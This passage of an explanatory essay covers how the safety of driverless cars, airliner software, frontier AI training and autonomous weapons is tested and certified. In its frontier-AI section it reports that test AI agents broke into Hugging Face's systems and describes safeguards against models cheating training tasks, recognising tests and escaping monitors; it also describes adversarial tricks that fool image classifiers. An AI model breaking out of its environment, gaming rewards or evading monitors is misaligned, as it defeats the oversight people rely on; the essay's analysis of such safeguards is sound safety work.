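Developers can also respond to a failure by narrowing the operational design domain, which is quick because they don't have to repair the software first. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the weather controls and map changes the company used that day to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood. These restrictions work only as well as the company can predict floods. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

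### What an update does to earlier evidence

Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not reveal a fault introduced by a later update. Suppose one version of a program has run for a million hours without a serious failure, which supports a failure rate below about one in 330,000 hours. The developers then update it, with a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. That chance alone adds one expected failure per 100,000 hours, which is over three times the earlier limit.

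Developers can regain some of this confidence quickly. The pilot fleet of 100 cars can run the new version for 3,000 hours in three days. If no failure occurs, the chance that the version contains such a fault falls from 1% to about 0.05%, so it is worth installing each update on a few cars first. But ruling out a fault that causes a failure once in a million hours takes 3 million hours, and by then the developers will probably have updated the program again. Staged release depends on repairs, and each repair is an update that weakens the evidence gathered from earlier versions.

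Suppliers face the same difficulty when they describe old software as "proven in use" and offer its service record as evidence for a new application. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) discusses a client with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for one function of an operating system. The client needed to show a rate of less than one failure in ten million hours, and 30 million failure-free hours would normally be enough to show that.

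They reject the claim because the client could not show that the 3/r rule's assumptions held. The rule assumes, for example, that the record of failures is complete and that the new use will have exactly the same mix of inputs. It also assumes that the program starts each run from a known state, but an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on, and that exact sequence is very unlikely to recur.

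A long record can also hide a dependency nobody knows about. In another of their examples, developers who had deliberately tried to avoid relying on GPS assured assessors that their software did not depend on it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

The claim is much stronger for something like a reactor's protection software, which can return to the same starting state after each demand. If the software version and the pattern of demands stay the same and the record of failures is complete, the record supports a numerical limit on the failure rate. A new use is seldom identical to the old one, but assessors can sometimes allow for the difference. Suppose one hour in 100,000 of the new use brings conditions missing from the old record, and the rest matches it exactly. A record of 100 million failure-free hours would support a limit of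 one failure in 33 million hours if there were no unfamiliar conditions. If the software might fail in every unfamiliar hour, the same record supports a limit of only about one failure in 100,000 hours.

### Whether the public has agreed to the test

Unlike passengers, pedestrians and children getting off a school bus do not choose to encounter a driverless taxi. Medical researchers normally need consent from the people they experiment on and must let them withdraw. Austin's school district in effect tried to withdraw by asking Waymo to stop operating around its schools when children were arriving or leaving, but Waymo refused. The district's lawyer wrote that it could not let the company "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

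Developers can reply that nobody asks pedestrians to consent to learner drivers, and that delay also leads to deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, postponing them by a year would result in about 4,000 more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated that releasing driverless cars when they were slightly safer than human drivers, then improving them, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades compared with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

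This reply assumes that the cars are already at least as safe as the drivers they replace. Waymo's injury record now supports that assumption for its usual city driving, but no developer has such a record when it first deploys its cars. The reply is also a weak answer to a request as limited as Austin's, because keeping a few cars away from schools for a few hours a day would hardly have delayed the technology.

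Individual crashes seldom settle whether a driverless car is safe enough. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road near her school, causing minor injuries. The company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that NHTSA is asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time. A more cautious driver might have been going slower before the child appeared.

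### What aviation learns from near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation authority set up a national reporting system in response. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially. NASA runs the system, so the reports do not go straight to the authority, which punishes violations. The authority normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Cummings says that sharing accident reports helped airlines solve the problems that automation brought in the 1990s, and criticises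 driverless-car companies for not sharing what they learn.

American rules require self-driving car companies to report crashes, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody. Pilots who make a mistake often know it and can describe it, whereas a self-driving car's log may show passing the bus as an ordinary decision, so somebody else has to notice the mistake. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded many of these mistakes.

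Even an excellent reporting system depends on failures giving some warning or doing limited harm the first time. Cruise estimated that its fleet had only a 5% to 40% chance of having a crash like the one in San Francisco in its first five million miles. If that crash had not happened, the company would have expanded its fleet with the same fault still present.

The problem is worse when a single failure kills many people. Suppose 100 new airliners each fly ten hours a day, and a fault that gives no warning causes an average of one crash per million flight hours, killing 150 people each time. The fleet has a 97% chance of flying its first month without a crash, so the airlines would probably buy more. Once 5,000 of the aircraft are flying, one will crash about every 20 days. Ruling out that crash rate by experience alone takes 3 million flight hours. If it is the true rate, the expected toll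 over those hours is still three crashes, which would kill 450 people.

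## Certification and safety cases

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the requirements for use. Authorities have certified airliners for decades without measuring whether the failure rate is low enough, because nobody can run a test of three billion hours. They accept other evidence instead, and an assessor needs to know what that evidence supports.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

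Aviation's best-known safety target allows each catastrophic failure condition to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore required that system faults in new designs cause no more than one serious accident per ten million hours. They arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them. A failure condition that nobody has listed gets no share, and no analyst checks it against the target. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

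The target applies to an aircraft function, such as pitch control, which depends on sensors, wiring, motors and computers. Analysts can estimate failure rates for most of the hardware. For the software, authorities accept evidence of careful development, usually under the standard DO-178C (2011). The worse the possible effect of a software error, the more objectives the developers must meet.

| Software level | Worst effect of an error | Rate allowed for the function | Objectives | Tests must show that |
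|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion hours | 71 | Each condition in a decision can change the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 69 | Each decision has gone both ways |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 62 | Each statement has run |

DO-178C does not set a failure rate of once in a billion hours for Level A software, though this table is easy to misread that way. Developers who meet all 71 objectives still have no failure rate to put in a fault tree.

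The lack of a failure rate for software can mislead the people who design the rest of the aircraft. In an example from Ashmore, a system fails if software and a mechanical part both fail, or if a third part fails. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 1 in 100 and the third part 1 in 100,000. If analysts assume that the software practically never fails, the third part looks like the main danger, and they spend their money on it. But if the software's rate is 1 in 100, it and the mechanical part fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as the third part fails.

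Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, objected that nobody had demonstrated a reliable link between following a development process and the quality of the product. One of the best projects he knew of delivered software with 0.04 defects per thousand lines, or four defects in a program of 100,000 lines. Ashmore replies, in effect, that the large amount of safety-critical software in service shows that such methods work. The computer scientist John Rushby made a similar point about airliners in 2011, adding that the incidents that did occur came mostly from faulty requirements. Both sides can be right, because the service record is a good reason to trust the process even though following it doesn't measure the product's quality.

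### Tracing a requirement to code

Suppose a requirement reads: "The warning shall sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet, the flaps are set for landing and the landing gear is not locked down." A programmer implements it as one decision with three conditions. Under DO-178C, developers link the requirement and that line of code in both directions, so that a reviewer can find a requirement nobody implemented or code that no requirement calls for.

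The three conditions combine in eight ways, but Level A needs only four tests of this decision: one in which all three conditions hold and the warning sounds, and three in which a different single condition is false and the warning stays silent. If tests written from the requirements never run another line of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. Structural coverage is therefore a way to look for unintended behaviour.

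Suppose engineers use a neural network to meet the requirement "The system shall find the runway in the camera picture from three nautical miles away." The code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers can link the requirement to this loop, but the same loop could also run a network trained to find cats. The behaviour depends on millions of trained numbers, and no reviewer can point to the ones that implement "runway" or "three nautical miles".

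Code coverage is also not a meaningful measure of testing for a neural network. The first test picture runs every statement in the loop that computes the network's output. Because the picture turns some units on and others off, it also takes both branches of the decision in that loop, so the test report shows 100% coverage after one picture. If the network has learned to look for the grass beside a runway, and will miss a runway in a desert, the coverage report can't reveal the flaw because all the code has already run.

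Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting units instead of lines of code. In the robot-arm network that engineers could check by hand, the readings (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) are enough to turn both units on and off. Those two tests provide almost no evidence about whether the arm can exceed its speed limit.

Trained neural networks are difficult to certify because reviewers cannot match a network's parts to its requirements. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, instead attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI, but a trained network that no longer changes is as deterministic as a landing-gear warning.

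### The newer rules

The aviation industry would like to use learned components. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. In 2019, EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, formed a joint committee to write a suitable standard. The committee began with a gap analysis, published by SAE International as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains how and why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI.

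The resulting standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, has taken a long time to develop. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September that year. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. Several newer documents cover road vehicles.

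| Document | Status | How it deals with failures nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's rules on AI trustworthiness | Proposed November 2025; comments closed February 2026 | Makers define the operating conditions, show that the network copes with new inputs within them, and supervise it where they cannot understand it well enough |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (aircraft) | Draft, with publication planned for 2026 | Makers define the operating conditions and collect data that represent them; training ends before approval |
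| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published December 2024 as a provisional specification | Makers argue that the remaining risk from AI errors is acceptable, and monitor vehicles in use |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023 | Makers write a safety case and measure in service whether its claims hold |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (automated driving) | Adopted June 2026 | Makers manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, test in three settings, write a safety case, and monitor and report |

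None of these documents sets a maximum rate for unlisted failures, because nobody could show before release that a product met it. Manufacturers describe where the system will operate, look for hazards there, and continue monitoring the system after approval. For the hazard search, ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448, which includes a search for unknown hazardous scenarios.

UL 4600 has the most useful idea for monitoring systems in service, which is to check the claims in a safety case against operating data. For example, a developer might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus less than once in a million encounters, and then count the violations. If the count is too high, the claim is false and the safety case needs revision, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody knows the cause. The developer has to identify the dangerous behaviour in advance, but not the software change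 that causes it.

The UN adopted two texts because countries approve cars differently. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as Europe and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The parallel technical regulation also suits the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the second text, lists testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

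Under the UNECE's global rules, makers of fully autonomous vehicles must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Without a fixed test, two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about what is reasonable. A fixed test would reduce that disagreement, but makers could design their systems just to pass it.

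Officials are already working on changes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a European Commission document from October that proposes an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. One example would be when Waymo's taxis froze after San Francisco lost power. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules as a beginning but does not regard them as definitive validation of the technology.

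### A small safety case, and how it fails

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators required one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Here is a very small safety case for the parking robot.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this garage, the robot injures somebody less than once in a million hours |
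| Sub-claim 1 | It fails to detect a person in its path less than once in 1,000 hours |
| Evidence | 3,000 hours of ordinary operation without such a failure |
| Sub-claim 2 | When it fails to detect someone, the bumper stops it harmlessly in all but one case in 1,000 |
| Evidence | 3,000 collisions with a padded dummy, all harmless |
| Sub-claim 3 | The sensor and the bumper fail independently |
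| Evidence | The bumper cuts the motor directly, without software or a shared sensor |
| Recorded doubt | A small child might be below the sensor's beam |
| Answer to the doubt | Engineers lowered the sensor before the tests and included a child-sized dummy |

By the 3/r rule, each set of tests gives 95% confidence in its sub-claim, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. If all three sub-claims are true, the multiplication gives an injury rate below one per million hours. Many real products have a weaker safety argument than this.

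Then the garage's owner has the floor polished, and the reflection makes the sensor give a wrong reading. The bumper touches an attendant and cuts the motor, as designed, but the wheels slide on the polished floor and the robot crushes his leg against a wall.

Every item of evidence is still true. The robot did run for 3,000 hours and hit the dummy 3,000 times, on rough concrete. But one cause has made all three sub-claims false. If the robot now misses a person once in ten hours and slides into half of those it misses, it injures somebody every 20 hours, or 50,000 times as often as claimed. The recorded doubt was sensible and the engineers dealt with it properly, but it did not concern this cause.

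### The Nimrod and the search for doubts

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review (2009), found the document full of errors. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

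Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argued in 2011 that the method makes such failures more likely. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The parking robot's engineers had no reason to change the floor during their tests, because they were getting the result they needed on the rough concrete.

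Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby answered this criticism in 2020 with a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. It requires authors and reviewers to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. They must investigate each defeater and record the outcome, including any remaining doubt. They may stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

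Using the method also means asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The robot's 3,000 hours on rough concrete are no evidence about whether polish makes it fail, because it would have passed either way. The third sub-claim should have prompted someone to ask what could disable both the sensor and the bumper. Something about the floor is a plausible answer, since the sensor looks across it and the wheels grip it.

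Assurance 2.0 is a good response to the charge of bias but a weaker one to ignorance, because a team can record only the doubts that somebody thinks of. The engineers who trusted the straps in the Boeing 737's fuselage would probably have recorded no doubt about neighbouring cracks joining up. A reviewer does get a list of the questions the team asked, and can notice that none of them was about floors. The list may also become very long, which Haddon-Cave was trying to avoid.

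### Safety cases for training AI models

No accepted standard exists for approving a general-purpose AI model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why they think a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on older safety-critical industries to rethink the foundations of such cases.

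OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea to training. That July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

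The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, and use partly trained models to attack the closed training environment. They would track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and would have to stop work past a set threshold. Monitors would watch the agents live and pause a run automatically, and the agents' records would go into storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

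Most of this is sensible engineering, but a list of safeguards is only part of a safety case. A safety case also needs a maximum acceptable probability of escape and an argument from evidence that the safeguards keep the probability below that limit. The monitor, for example, needs a measured rate of missed escapes, and that rate has to hold for a model more capable than any used to measure it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. In a form of staged release, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

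OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review the decision and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee it, but no public authority has to accept the safety case. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposes that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

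In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi doubts that the September guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement. He also mentions a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a standards body by early 2027. Such a body could supply the missing standard, but the companies founding it would also be the ones that have to meet that standard.

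### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had accepted standards, a public authority and decades of experience with the same kind of product, all of which OpenAI lacks here. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners still crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

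On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it with the switches on his control column, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after he released them. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines flight left Addis Ababa, and 157 people died.

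MCAS was deterministic, had no learned components, and issued the commands its designers had specified for a steep angle. Better tracing or fuller coverage would have confirmed that the code matched its requirements.

The error was in the safety assessment, where Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. That assumption determined how closely everyone examined the system. A major failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic rating would have made the limit 10,000 times stricter and ruled out relying on one sensor, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic outcome.

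In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It did not properly reassess the danger, and key staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the tail without simulating the broken sensor. In the real flights, the sensor also made the control column shake and triggered warnings about speed and altitude, and the pilots had to make sense of all of this at once.

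In Boeing's defense, the four-second assumption followed official guidance, and 737 pilots had always trained to handle a tail that moves by itself. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before the crash, and that crew landed safely, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit who suggested switching off the tail's motor. Investigators can also pick out the email that turned out to be right more easily after a crash than anyone could have before it.

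Still, specific doubts about MCAS arose early. According to a 2020 investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in 2012, and found the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In Assurance 2.0, both would be defeaters. The test pilot's response time would directly contradict the claim that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the conflict would stand until somebody resolved it. Even then, the people who knew about the test would have had to record it where the FAA could see it.

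The failure was foreseeable, and some people at Boeing had partly foreseen it. A simulator test with one false reading, all the alarms sounding, and ordinary airline pilots at the controls would probably have settled the question.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came before the repair was ready. In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesign that Boeing could have built with the technology it had in 2012. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can never overpower the pilot's control column.

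## Testing an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action, is as hard to test as a driverless car or an airliner, and its testers must also allow for an enemy who benefits when it fails. That enemy will deliberately cause false sensor readings, such as those that occurred by accident before the two 737 MAX crashes.

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires tests before a weapon goes into use and after changes to it, and a review by senior officials for some weapons. The Pentagon has since added a 2024 manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and a 2025 guidebook on developmental tests, which come before operational ones.

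### Requirements without a number

The directive mainly concerns the "unintended engagement", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It counts decoys, jamming, coding errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so a manufacturer can't excuse a failure by saying nobody had listed its cause.

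A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. This is a good requirement because a run-time monitor can enforce it with a clock and a position fix, without recognising any target. But the monitor needs the correct position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation.

However, the directive doesn't state how rare unintended engagements must be. It requires that they be reduced to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never attacked would have the lowest risk. A senior official sets the minimum thresholds. Testers need a threshold before they can plan their tests. By the 3/r rule, showing that fewer than one attack in 100 goes wrong takes about 300 trials without a failure. For one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

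*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) points out that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete because people write them by analogy with human behaviour. For example, a weapon might be required to recognise tanks as reliably as a trained gunner, but that requirement omits the gunner's ability to notice a tank crew waving a white flag.

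### Laboratory and simulation tests

Engineers can prove some properties of a weapon before firing it. Haugh and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. They add that any change to the system may invalidate such a proof. Nobody can prove that a weapon attacks only soldiers, for the same reason that nobody can prove that a network recognises every stop sign.

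Most of the remaining laboratory work is simulation. In an earlier IDA paper, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) are pessimistic about how much of a weapon's behaviour simulation can cover. They conclude that there are too many possible combinations of a system's inputs, memory, mission and courses of action to test "even a representative sample".

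Sparrow and colleagues' second reason for this conclusion is that testers of autonomous systems are unlikely to know how often each situation will occur, even when there is no enemy. This reason is stronger than the number of combinations, which doesn't justify the conclusion by itself. A pollster needs about the same number of respondents in a country of 300 million as in one of three million, and testers who knew the frequencies could sample an enormous set of situations in the same way.

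They are not pessimistic about testing every automatic function. Ordinary testing works well for anti-lock brakes, for example, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. They also note that the Pentagon already accepts explosives based on analyses that put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, which nobody can demonstrate by testing. They want similar arguments for autonomous systems, using all the available evidence. Such an argument is close to a safety case and has the same weakness, which is that it can miss a flaw if nobody thinks to raise the right doubt.

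### Instrumenting the system's reasoning

Both IDA papers recommend recording what happens inside the system as well as what it does. Suppose a test weapon attacks an ambulance. It may have labelled the ambulance as an armoured vehicle, in which case the engineers need better training pictures. It may have labelled it correctly but wrongly inferred from its position in a convoy that it was carrying troops. Or it may have got both right and chosen the ambulance anyway, because of an error in the rule that ranks targets. Each fault needs a different repair, and engineers can't tell which one occurred from the attack alone.

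Sparrow and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as an example of why such diagnosis is needed. The NTSB could later explain the crash largely because Uber's software had recorded its classifications.

The reasoning of a neural network is much harder to record in a useful form. A complete record of its internal numbers is too large for anyone to understand, and a small part of that record may leave out the cause of the network's behaviour. Engineers can instead design a system to report its own reasons, but Haugh and colleagues point out that somebody then has to verify the reports, which again requires examining the system's internal workings. They distinguish four uses for explanations: finding the cause of a fault, predicting behaviour, learning the limits within which the system is dependable, and helping operators trust it the right amount. An explanation that helps engineers find a fault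 may not help a commander predict what the weapon will do.

### What twenty live shots establish

In live trials, testers fire the weapon at targets on a range. Missiles are expensive, so testers may be able to afford only a few dozen shots. If each shot fails with probability p, the chance of n shots without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When no shot fails, setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that the trial has not ruled out at 95% confidence.

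| Shots without a failure | Failure probability may still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the weapon fails once in 20 shots, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 22%, compared with 14% if it never fails. Dividing the shots among different conditions weakens the result for each one. Sixty shots without a failure give an overall limit of 5%, but if the testers fired 20 in desert, 20 in forest and 20 in a town, the limit for the town is still 14%.

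These figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Many live-fire tests check whether the weapon hits its assigned target, but an autonomous weapon has little opportunity to choose the wrong target when the only object on the range is an old tank. To measure how often it would attack a school bus, testers have to include school buses in the tests.

Instead of firing missiles, testers can carry the weapon's sensors and software under an aircraft, fly over a mixture of vehicles and record what it would have attacked. Three thousand passes without a wrong choice would support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the rate of wrong choices, at a small fraction of the cost of 3,000 missiles. The passes have to be independent, however. Flying over the same ten trucks all summer would tell the testers little about how the weapon responds to other vehicles.

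The test range also has to be safe. Testers normally rely on the equipment operator's training and common sense, but Haugh and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon may make many of the operator's decisions while its software still contains major bugs.

### An enemy who changes the operational profile

A driverless taxi provides evidence of its reliability on every trip, but most weapons stay in storage during peacetime. When they are used, the results may be hard to collect, because a missile destroys itself and its target may be far behind enemy lines. If it hit a tractor instead of a tank, the military that fired it may never find out. Reports in 2026 of fully autonomous attacks in Ukraine are therefore weak evidence of reliability unless someone also counted the attacks that hit the wrong target.

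An enemy will look for situations in which the weapon fails. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons, describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot sentry without being detected. Engineers had spent days training the system on Marines walking around. Two of the eight somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human guard would have noticed the two Marines giggling under the box, but the training data contained only people walking.

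Changes to an image that people cannot see can also make image recognition fail. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, by Daniele Amoroso, Denise Garcia and Guglielmo Tamburrini, takes its title from a 2013 experiment. Researchers calculated tiny changes to the pixels in a picture of a school bus that made a neural network label it an ostrich. Amoroso and his co-authors worry about weapons that make mistakes no soldier would make, such as attacking a bus full of children because the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

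An enemy can rarely edit the pixels inside a weapon's camera, but a physical object can have the same effect. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a plastic turtle whose shell pattern made a standard image-recognition network label it a rifle from most angles. The researchers knew exactly how the network worked, which an enemy might not. But attackers beat the Go program KataGo without being able to inspect its internals, and an army that captures an unexploded weapon can study it at leisure.

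An enemy can also exploit a safety feature. Haugh and colleagues suggest that somebody could repeatedly trigger an unmanned aircraft's collision avoidance by creating the illusion of nearby objects. The same trick would bother a human pilot much less.

The other danger is that one trick may work on every copy. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. Suppose testers have shown that a drone picks the wrong target in at most 1% of attacks. An army that launches 1,000 of them might expect about ten mistakes, but there could be several hundred if the enemy has found a paint pattern that fools the software.

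Testers can reduce this risk by having people play the enemy. The directive requires evidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries". A good team may find a trick like the cardboard box before the enemy does, but it can't find every trick, and as with KataGo, others may still work after the ones it finds are fixed.

### Operational tests with troops, and the Patriot shootdowns

In an operational test, the soldiers who will use the weapon operate it in conditions as close as possible to combat. A system's designers know what its warnings mean, so only a test with ordinary users will show whether other people understand them. Two shootdowns by American Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show why that understanding matters. A Patriot battery tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and either recommends targets to its crew or attacks them automatically.

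On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rule was very broad because it had to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado matched it while descending towards its airfield. The board thought the rule should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

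Several other protections failed. The Tornado had a device that should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio challenge, but the device didn't reply, probably because of a power fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they believed they were under attack. Their training had covered typical threats but not taught them to recognise false alarms.

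On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready so that the crew could fire if they had to. But the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own inquiry in 2005. The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for the war the designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive together and people would be too slow. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, although people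 are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right.

Earlier tests and exercises had revealed one of the problems. The panel reported that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Exercises of a normal size could easily miss the other problem. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. At that rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights has a 95% chance of ending without a shootdown. Ruling out that rate would have taken about 60,000 flights without a shootdown, and the exercises would have had to include aircraft with broken transponders and batteries without their radios. Firing Patriots at dummy missiles would not have tested for this, however often they hit.

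### Senior review

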